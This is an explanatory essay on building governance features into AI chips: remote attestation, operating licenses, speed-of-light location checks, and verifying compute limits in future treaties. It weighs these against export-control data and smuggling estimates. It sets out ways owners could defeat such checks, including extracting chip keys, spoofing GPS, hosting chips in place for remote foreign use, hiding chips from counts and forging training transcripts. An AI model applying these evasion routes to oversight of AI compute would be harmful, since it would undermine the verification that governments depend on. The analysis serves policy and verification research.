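# The strategic case for and against building governance into AI hardware

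## What it means to build governance into AI chips

AI chips are processors made for training and running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. A governance feature lets someone other than the chip's owner check or limit how the chip is used. It can be built into the chip itself, its firmware or an attached module. Other names for these features in the literature are "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and "on-chip governance". The verifier is the party that receives and judges the evidence a chip produces, and it could be a chipmaker, a government, a treaty body or a customer. Governments and chipmakers disagree about whether to add such features and how far to rely on them.

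### Why chips attract rule-makers

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them and send them abroad, but chips are physical goods that can't be copied this way, and a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rests much of its case on this difference. Officials can also count chips, and a frontier developer may train on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a quantity that is hard to hide.

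The supply of high-end AI chips depends on a few firms. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML sells machines that the most advanced factories need. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them could avoid affecting phones, cars and laptops.

This concentration may not last. O'Gara and colleagues point to the chip projects of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as signs of a more fragmented market. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a few firms are already losing the ability to put a feature into nearly every advanced chip.

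### The building blocks

Most of the proposals depend on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

Chipmakers already use signatures to protect firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The maker signs each version, and the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. Some chips also reject older versions with known flaws. In many designs, a small dedicated processor called a security module does these checks.

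The chip itself holds a different private key. Nvidia fuses one into each H100 during manufacture. As long as the owner cannot read the key out, it identifies the chip, because no other chip can produce the same signature.

Remote attestation uses these pieces to let a verifier check a chip from a distance. The chip records a measurement, such as which firmware it has loaded, signs it with its own key and sends it to the verifier. Google uses a version of this to check that the chips in its data centers remain uncompromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. With more work, a developer could attest to how much computation went into a training run without handing over the code or the data.

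An operating license is a renewable digital permission without which the chip stops or slows down. O'Gara and colleagues break the scheme into three parts. The license grants an amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. A meter on the chip counts the work done. When the allowance runs out, a throttle cuts the chip's performance until the owner loads a new license. The issuer signs each license to prevent forgery, numbers it to prevent reuse, and ties it to one chip's identity so that it will not unlock another. Intel already sells something similar called Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they have bought.

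These mechanisms fail if the owner can open the chip and copy the key or disable the meter. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly see that this has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent it, at least for any attacker worth worrying about. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. The harder problem is that the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time, while chip security has mostly protected owners against outsiders.

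### A worked example: location from delay

Location verification is the simplest feature to follow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, an export-control researcher, uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

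Suppose the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel out and back, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in a millisecond, which gives

$$d_{\max} = \frac{10\ \text{ms}}{2} \times 300\ \text{km/ms} = 1{,}500\ \text{km}.$$

The chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, or within 1,000 km if the signal went by optical fiber, where light moves at about 200 km per millisecond.

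A chip's owner can delay its reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light could have carried it. A slow reply therefore does not prove that the chip is far away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, recommends a fixed cutoff. If a reply takes longer, the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is somewhere forbidden.

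A smuggler could beat any estimate based on normal internet delays by leasing private fiber, which avoids the detours and queues of ordinary traffic. Private fiber can't beat a limit based on the speed of light in glass, but a radio or satellite link might. Only the speed of light in a vacuum covers every case. If the test uses that speed, however, many chips that haven't been smuggled will fail because their replies arrive too late. Based on some experiments with real network delays, IAPS guesses that this could happen more than half the time.

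The verifier also needs servers close to the chips, with good connections, because a slow reply can't rule out distant locations. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow could come from anywhere on Earth. To rule out Qingdao, on the Chinese coast about 600 km away, a server in Seoul would need a reply in under 4 milliseconds.

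GPS would be far more precise, but IAPS cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often fail to penetrate data-center walls. Transformer reports that the delay method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. IAPS estimates that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The scheme depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who extracts the key can load it onto a second machine in the approved country and let that machine answer in the chip's place.

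### Reporting, proving and stopping

Supporters and opponents often conflate three different capabilities: reporting a fact about a chip, proving that fact to someone who doubts it, and stopping the chip.

Reporting is the weakest form of hardware governance. Counters on H100s already track operations, memory accesses and power use, and a company could pass those figures to a regulator, but the regulator would have to trust the company to report them accurately. Ansari notes that engineers designed these counters for debugging and that ordinary firmware interfaces can reach them, which makes them weak evidence when a company is determined to cheat.

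Proving requires a measurement that the owner cannot forge, signed with a key that the owner cannot read. Rival governments would need such proof before relying on each other's figures. This capability costs more to build than reporting does, and it gives the verifier no control over the chip.

Stopping means the chip loses some or all of its function. This can happen when a license expires or when a cap limits how many chips may connect at high speed. Such a cap leaves each chip working but prevents the owner from joining thousands of them into a training cluster.

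A design can have one of these powers without the others. A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country and leave it running at full speed. An operating license can shut down a chip that never sends out any information, because the license only has to be sent to the chip. Privacy objections therefore apply mainly to reporting and proving, while objections about who controls the hardware apply mainly to stopping. Designers can also combine the powers. IAPS discusses "region locking", which disables a chip or limits some of its functions if the verifier cannot confirm its location.

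Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which is close to the same division, and rates how close each is to being usable. Those ready today are mostly outside the chip and include cloud providers' records, physical inspection and export controls. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches still need research, and a treaty would depend most on these. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, using the more cautious figure where sources disagreed.

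### From software to fixed circuits

Features also differ in how much they require changing the hardware. A delay-based location check is among the least demanding, because it is software that uses an identity the chip already has. It probably needs no new hardware, and chipmakers could add it to chips they have already sold.

Governance can also be built in at a deeper level, in a chip's firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal operating license that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features.

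Other proposals require redesigned chips. CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip and blocking the chip from operating without current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license. It estimated that this would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic the chip needs to work. Removing one block would achieve little, and ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

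The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, is at the far end of the range. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) assumes that AI rules will hold only if governments can be sure that no credible effort could violate them. Ansari describes a version in which a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and checks everything that goes in or out. If someone breaks the seal, the device can wipe its secrets and permanently disable itself by blowing internal fuses.

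The deeper designs should be harder to remove, but they arrive later and do nothing for the chips already in use.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Two words dominate the public argument, and people use both loosely. The first, "backdoor," means a way into a device that lets a third party get around the owner's protections to read data or take control. A backdoor doesn't have to be secret. In the 1990s, the US government openly promoted the Clipper chip, developed by the National Security Agency, which had a backdoor that let government agencies listen to encrypted voice messages once they had shown legal authority. Concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from being widely adopted.

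A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a working device at will. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the term more narrowly, for controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent", and rejects the idea entirely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) dates that statement to August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips.

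Neither word describes a location check, which gives a rough distance without giving access to the owner's data. Neither describes remote attestation, as long as the owner knows what the chip is signing.

It is harder to decide whether an operating license counts as a kill switch. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that offline licensing does not imply shutdown at will, and that it does not advocate such a power. A license already on the chip does keep working until the chip has used it up, even if the issuer changes its mind. But the issuer's control depends on how long each license lasts. A year-long license gives the issuer little day-to-day hold over the owner, while an hour-long one gives it something very close to a kill switch. Disclosing the license in the sales contract would take it outside Nvidia's wording, though a buyer with no other supplier may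 not feel that they had much choice in consenting. A control that lets an official switch off a particular chip on command is a kill switch in the plain sense of the term, whether or not it is disclosed.

Firmware updates make it harder still to distinguish a chip feature that only checks from one that can shut the chip down. The CNAS design of January 2024 would require owners to install new firmware. This would help close security holes, but whoever signs the firmware could later turn a harmless check into a means of shutdown, so a buyer has to judge the signer as well as the feature.

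### Where the proposals came from

The general idea is older than the controls on AI chips. *Digitizing Export Controls*, published in December 2021 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, examined how software and hardware could track exported goods and restrict them to authorized users. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department broadly restricted sales of AI chips to China. A year later it tightened those limits and extended license requirements to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on.

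With the 2023 rules, Commerce asked for hardware-based solutions that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and indicated that it might exempt chips that had them. Two papers followed in January 2024. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* on January 8, and the research organization RAND released a working paper on January 18 about technical solutions for exempting chips from the controls. RAND's ideas included a "fixed set" of chips that could communicate quickly only with one another, and chips that would drop to 1% of their performance when their license expired.

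The proposals began partly as a trade of better-secured chips for lighter restrictions. CNAS already saw a broader use for them in enforcing future international agreements on AI. A later US bill, the Chip Security Act, would, as introduced, make security mechanisms mandatory on advanced chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### The case for and the case against

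Supporters argue that current export controls are blunt. Once a chip has left the exporter, officials have no reliable way to know who holds it, so they restrict whole countries, including many harmless users. Chips that could prove their location, or that ran only under license, would let officials permit more sales and restrict only the users who worry them. The same features could let rival governments check each other's compliance with an AI agreement that neither would accept on trust, without exposing code or data. Much of the underlying technology is already on the market. Since new hardware takes years to design and spread, supporters want the features in place early, and CNAS stresses that nobody would have to use them immediately.

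Skeptics answer that the drawbacks are certain, while the benefits depend on safeguards that nobody has yet proved can withstand a capable attacker who owns the chip. Chipmakers would pay for the design and testing. Their customers would have to deal with false alarms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of these could disrupt work in clusters of thousands of chips. If someone secretly breaks a safeguard, officials who still trust it may relax other protections. The government that holds the power to stop chips could also abuse it, as could anyone who steals it. Ansari expects many states to find a concentrated power of remote shutdown unacceptable. A country that fears such a shutdown has a reason to build its own chips without the feature, and each country that succeeds reduces the share of the world's computing power that the feature can reach.

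## Rules aimed at particular users and uses

The claim that governance features would make export controls more precise rests on three premises. The first is that rules that sort buyers by country and chips by performance are coarse, so they stop harmless buyers and still miss smugglers. The second is that a governance feature can distinguish permitted cases from forbidden ones. The third is that governments will use that information to loosen the coarse rules.

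The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that location checks would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. Without them, it argues, BIS must choose between restricting sales broadly, which pushes buyers toward Chinese chips, and approving more sales, which lets more smuggling through.

### What the current rules miss

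Before November 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. A rule that took effect on November 19 added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that require a license. The reason given, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), was "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which means moving legally exported chips to a user or country not allowed to have them. The rule applies to legitimate buyers, such as a Malaysian university, as well as to smugglers' shell companies.

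Limits on performance have a different weakness, which is that chipmakers can design products to fall just below them. Nvidia did this for China with the A800 and H800. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts those chips only 10 to 30% behind their unrestricted counterparts. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s that it bought before BIS banned both chips in October 2023.

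Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. CNAS (2023) guessed that the total for that year would be in the hundreds, or possibly the low thousands. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled two smuggling routes and used press investigations to set values for factors such as the number of sellers and the chips each sold in a year. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though some were probably fake.

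The newest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a total of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first took public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected cases, using a guessed detection rate with a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each handles. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

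These figures support each other less than they appear to, because Epoch AI took much of its seller data from Grunewald and Fist. Two sets of allegations, against employees of the server maker Supermicro and about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. They allege that most of the servers went on to China, but give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth arrived. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than five.

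BIS has few people to look for these chips. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, with one officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency's 2024 enforcement budget was $55 million, less than the profit they think smugglers made on three reported deals.

Even an inspection may not reveal much. Grunewald and Fist retell a case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented data-center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

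There is less evidence that coarse rules stop harmless buyers. These estimates cover smuggled chips and leave out honest companies that lost a purchase or waited months for a license, so they don't measure how much more legitimate trade a finer rule would allow.

### Location, users and purposes

Location is the easiest of the relevant facts to verify, and Nvidia has begun verifying it commercially. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

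That number shows a large deployment is practical, but not that it catches smugglers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations during audits. The tool's cryptographic proof of identity also covers only the two newest generations of chips, which excludes the H100.

A working location check would reveal that a chip had moved. Because each chip has its own identity, BIS could also trace a missing one back to the exporter and the buyer. Grunewald and Fist see this tracing as a large part of the check's value, because BIS currently lacks the serial numbers and company names it needs to open a case.

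Establishing who is using a chip is harder. A chip can prove which chip it is, but it cannot verify who owns the company that operates it. The November rule, which also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, relies on paperwork for this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data center's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly controls them. An operating license could name a permitted customer, but the issuer would still rely on the same documents.

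Checking a chip's location does not help where the United States has approved sales to China itself. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A location check could confirm that a chip was in the Tencent data center its license required, but not whether it was running a video game or a military simulation.

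The purpose of a computation is harder still to verify. Remote attestation could confirm the size of a training run and, CNAS suggests, the dataset the developer used. Those facts would support a rule about very large training runs, but they often don't show what the computation is for. A weather office and a missile designer can use the same fluid-dynamics program. The November rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products. To apply that exemption through the chip, a verifier would need evidence about the model and its data, which the owner may have good commercial reasons to keep private.

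So the targeting that will be possible soon is mostly by location. That suits a rule meant to keep chips out of China, but it is much less useful for a rule meant to separate civilian users from military ones.

### A 10,000-chip order from Malaysia

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 10,000 H100s. Several cases in Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 per chip, so the order is worth around $250 million. In China the chips might sell for one and a half to two times as much.

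Under a ban, Nvidia and its distributors lose the sale. An honest buyer has to rent computing power elsewhere or buy chips from a supplier outside US control. A front for smugglers also loses the order, but its backers can try again from a country without a ban. Grunewald and Fist put the cost of a new shell company at a few thousand dollars. The ban is easiest on BIS, which doesn't have to investigate chips that never ship.

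Under an ordinary license, BIS examines the buyer before the chips leave. This has been the rule for Malaysia since November, except that buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. An honest company gets its chips after a wait, and Nvidia makes the sale. A smuggler with convincing papers does best under this system, because the shipment is legal and the region's only BIS officer has many other sites to visit.

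Under a license with location verification, the chips must also respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,800 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a message would take 12 milliseconds to get there and back, so a faster reply rules out China. Cambodia, which is also under a US arms embargo, is about 800 km away, so ruling it out requires a reply within a little over 5 milliseconds. If the data center is in the same city as the server, its chips should be able to reply fast enough to rule out both countries.

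If the chips leave Malaysia, their replies to location checks slow down or stop. This exposes the smuggler, who probably can't place a second order under the same name but still has 10,000 chips that keep working unless the feature can also shut them down. A front company could avoid exposure by leaving the chips in Kuala Lumpur, where they would pass every location check, and letting a Chinese customer use them remotely.

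The check creates new work for an honest company, which has to keep its chips connected to the verifier and explain any that fail to respond. If 1% of 10,000 chips failed to respond in a month for innocent reasons, the company would have to account for 100 of them. It benefits overall only if BIS approves an order that the agency would otherwise have refused or delayed. If BIS would have granted an ordinary license anyway, the check leaves the company slightly worse off.

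### Whether governments would loosen the rules

In principle, a better check should lead to more approvals. Let $B$ be the benefit of selling to an honest buyer, $H$ the harm of selling to a smuggler, and $p$ the chance that the buyer is a smuggler. If the check averts a fraction $d$ of the harm, approval makes sense when

$$(1-p)B > p(1-d)H.$$

Suppose a smuggled order does nine times as much harm as an honest order does good. With no check, an official should approve only orders with less than a 10% chance of smuggling. A check that averts half the harm raises that limit to about 18%. Some honest buyers who looked too risky before would get their chips, provided the official hasn't overestimated how well the check works.

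However, officials may not weigh the two sides this way. Congress is likely to blame them if chips reach the Chinese military, but much less likely to blame them for a lost sale. An official who gives no weight to lost sales in effect sets $B$ to zero and will refuse every order that carries any remaining risk.

In 2024, CNAS proposed an "advance export market commitment", under which Commerce would promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they built specified security features. CNAS borrowed the idea from vaccine policy, where governments have guaranteed a market to companies that develop a vaccine. Commerce might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to stop presuming that it will deny licenses for lower-risk customers in China. The scheme would need no public money, because the reward would be revenue that the controls now block.

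The chipmaker has to pay up front for a later reward, and a new administration can rewrite an export rule in the meantime. A vaccine commitment, by contrast, is a binding contract. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, along with a program for approving trusted data centers in advance, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center that had spent money to qualify for that program would have gained little from it.

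Skeptics go further and expect governments to keep adding new controls on top of old ones. The record since 2022 gives them considerable support. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term but uneven expansion of chip controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Of the two other bills going in with it, one would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) supports the Chip Security Act but says it does not reduce the need for strong export controls.

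Governments do sometimes loosen controls, but neither of the two examples here is a clear case of a security feature earning an exporter better terms. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments. In December 2025, it also agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, a decision Lau and colleagues trace to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

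The November rule's exemption for US-headquartered buyers comes closer, because it offers lighter treatment in return for information. But it depends on the buyer's nationality and monthly reports, not on whether the chips can verify their location. Fleet Intelligence had been generally available since May.

Supporters can still make the more modest argument that governance features might slow the tightening of export controls without reversing it. BIS required licenses for chip exports to Malaysia because of the risk of diversion, and a few years of reliable location data might have given it a reason not to. This is untested because Nvidia made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds only after the rule took effect.

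Commerce could answer much of the ratchet objection by putting the requirement and the reward in the same rule. For example, it could exempt chips in the five newly added countries from individual licenses if the chips pass regular location checks. CNAS made a similar recommendation in 2024, that license terms vary with a chip's security features. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so exporters can ask for such an exemption before they pay for the features.

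## Checking compliance with future agreements

Unlike an export control, which one government can impose by itself, an agreement to limit AI development needs at least two governments, and each has to believe that the others are complying. Supporters think governance features could help, because a chip could report how it is being used even inside buildings that are closed to a rival's officials.

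### Why willing rivals may fail to agree

Two governments might both prefer that neither trains a certain dangerous kind of AI model, yet each may still train one for fear that the other is doing so in secret. Inspections could ease that fear, but an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see things worth stealing or attacking.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the transparency–security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that neither side expects to gain from it (the transparency requirement), without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

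Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm. In each period B can secretly spend $k$ on arming, which succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$. Let $G$ be what B gains from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished. Let $S$ be the value a deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of conflict, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. Leaving out the model's discount for time, B will comply if

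$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain by trying.

With the invented values $S = 10$, $G = 60$ and $k = 1$, A must detect about 16% of failed attempts if arming has a 5% chance of success per period, and about 44% if the chance is 10%. If any monitoring good enough to detect more than 30% would also show A how to win a war, a deal is possible when the chance is 5% but not when it is 10%, although both sides would gain from it.

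Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several real negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage without inspectors.

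The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and when it happens in the same place as other secrets. AI training has both problems. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware. The data center may also hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), private data and customers' work. The largest training runs are easier to check because they need big, conspicuous sites. Coe and Vaynman give the same reason for thinking that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons.

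### Proving one fact about a training run

A governance feature could ease the trade-off if it made a check more reliable without making it more revealing. In the simplest version, which O'Gara and colleagues call compute accounting, each chip signs a count of its own work. A verifier adds up the counts and compares the total with an agreed limit, without seeing the code, the data or the model. The total does reveal the size of a rival's largest training run, which is useful intelligence, but an inspector inside the building would learn far more.

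But a developer can leave chips out. If it trains on 10,000 chips and submits counts from only 6,000, every signature will be valid but the total will be about 40% too low. The verifier therefore also needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues add that a cheating developer could split the work among several data centers, or mix in irrelevant computation to disguise the work.

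Shavit's proposal deals with this by starting from the chips instead of the developer's report. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Anyone holding the file can recompute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that they know how many each developer has.
2. From time to time, firmware on each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each one saves only its own piece.
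3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate points.
4. Inspectors pick a random sample of chips and read the hashes of their snapshots. For each one, the developer has to supply the hash of a matching transcript.
5. The two sides jointly re-run parts of the training, in a way that keeps the contents secret, to confirm that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.
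6. The inspectors check the confirmed transcript against the rule. This could be a cap on total computation, a ban on certain training data or a limit on how well the model may score on a test.

Sampling works well against large violations. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them (1%) in a secret run, and each of those 1,000 saved a snapshot. A random sample of $n$ chips misses all of them with probability of about $0.99^n$, so inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the secret run used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The scheme is designed for opponents who will cheat only if they can still appear compliant, and a 95% risk of exposure should deter most of them.

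### What nobody has built yet

Shavit offered a high-level design and a list of open problems. One of the hardest is in the fifth step, where a dishonest developer might invent an innocent-looking transcript that ends in the same weights as the forbidden run. Earlier research on "proof of learning" showed ways to demonstrate that a given training process produced a given model, but inspectors also need to know that no other valid transcript could have produced it. The two governments would also need a computer for the re-run, and each would have to be sure that the other had not rigged or bugged it.

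The chips also have gaps. The H100 can encrypt data passing between a single chip and its host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues think that protecting a run across many chips would probably also require encrypting the faster links between them. Checking the training data is also difficult, because large runs divide the work and only some of the chips handle the input.

The first step is to count the chips, which may already be infeasible for older ones. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Smuggling has made this worse, because official counts would miss diverted chips. Inspectors can't expect to detect training runs small enough to use only uncounted chips. They would also need to catch violations quickly, because once a forbidden model exists, its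 owner can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware.

Some parts of such a system now exist as prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines re-computation with network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's growth, and its one-rack pilot is a much easier test than a data center with 100,000 chips and an owner determined to cheat. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

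### Agreeing on the checks before the limits

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who developed the flexHEG design, claim that updatable rules would let governments agree on how to check compliance before they agree on how much training to allow. Governments could install the sealed processors first and load a rule later. Negotiators would not have to choose a limit today that new algorithms might make obsolete within a year.

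However, the checks and the limits are harder to separate than this suggests. Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a little cheating matters less. Similarly, hardware good enough to verify a loose cap on training might be inadequate for a strict one. Flexible hardware could let the parties set the limits later, but they would have to decide at the start who can change the rules. If every update needs both governments' signatures, either can block a tighter limit indefinitely. If one government can update the rules alone, it has something close to a kill switch in the other's data centers.

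### Whether political will is the real obstacle

Skeptics can accept that all of this engineering works and still doubt that it would lead to an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that enforceability matters only if both sides are open to a deal in principle.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model distinguishes four situations: both players are content to pause, both prefer to race, the leader pauses while the player behind rushes to catch up, or both want to pause but fear that the other will take advantage. Better checks are most useful in the last case. They do little when two governments would each rather race whatever the other does.

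Public statements in 2026 suggest that the US government is not seeking a pause. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this sees an enormous gain from cheating on an agreement and expects a rival to see one too.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring gave away no military advantage, however strong the temptation to cheat. This seems to offer supporters an answer, but the result assumes that arming is pure waste, so both sides save money by stopping. Training AI models also produces revenue, medicines and software. A government that limits training gives up those benefits, and if they are large enough, the deal produces no net gain for the two sides to share.

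Supporters have a better reply in Harack (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, which argues that early research can reduce the costs and security concerns of verification and so change what is politically possible. The Cold War gives this some support. Coe and Vaynman attribute the SALT I agreement on missiles to the superpowers' growing confidence that they could monitor each other from outside, and the later treaty on intermediate-range missiles to a change in how risky the two sides thought inspections would be. But in both cases the governments were already negotiating. Better checks helped them reach agreement, but this doesn't show that better checks can persuade unwilling governments to negotiate.

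### Trusting a chip that a rival designed

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover many chips designed by American companies, and China would have reason to distrust them in both countries. Chips in Chinese data centers might leak information or shut down. A Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over such fears in 2025. Chips in American data centers might report false figures that benefit their owners. If someone at the factory kept copies of the chips' private keys, they could sign false reports, and China would receive them with valid signatures.

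Publishing the design of the security module would let engineers from both countries search it for flaws, but it wouldn't prove that the manufactured chips match the design. Each side could check this by taking apart randomly chosen chips, though this destroys them and might still miss a small, well-hidden change.

Joint manufacture could go further by having each government supply its own security module, with its own key, and counting a report only if both modules had signed it. This would prevent either government from forging a report alone, but a government could still program its module to withhold a signature so that a compliant rival appeared to be cheating.

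Instead of trusting the AI chip's reports, the checking side could build its own verifier, such as a network tap with a separate computer that re-runs some of the recorded work. The host country would worry about having a rival's equipment in its data center, and would want to examine the device and control everything it sends out. Governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A data center's network traffic contains far more secrets than a missile count, so the device would have to reveal very little beyond whether the host had complied.

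The trust problem therefore looks worst for schemes that depend entirely on one country's chips. Separate devices avoid part of the problem, but they weaken the case for redesigning the chips themselves.

### What people asked for in 2026

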